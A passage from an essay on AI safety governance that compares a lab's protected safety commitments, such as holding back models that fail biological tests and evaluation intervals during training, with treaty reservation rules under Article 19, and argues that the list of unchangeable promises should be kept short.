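Calder could do without the panel and list the promises it will never change. Article 19(a) works the same way for reservations that a treaty specifically prohibits, while Article 19(c) leaves the rest to judgement. A list is cheaper than a panel and more predictable. If it includes "Calder will hold back any model that fails its biological test", anyone can see that Calder may not replace "will hold back" with "will consider holding back".

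A list works badly in the compute example. Calder could lengthen the interval to sixteenfold or even a thousandfold without changing a protected promise to test models during training, but protecting the fourfold interval as well would prevent Calder from adopting the safer combination of a longer interval and a wider buffer. The drafters would have to know in advance which details will matter, and Anthropic's experience with its sixfold buffer suggests that they often won't.

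Treaty negotiators can combine a list of prohibitions with the purpose test. Calder could likewise protect two or three promises absolutely, such as holding back a model that fails its tests, and leave intervals, methods and deadlines to the panel. The list should be short, because Calder would have to keep every promise on it, even one it later learned was a mistake.
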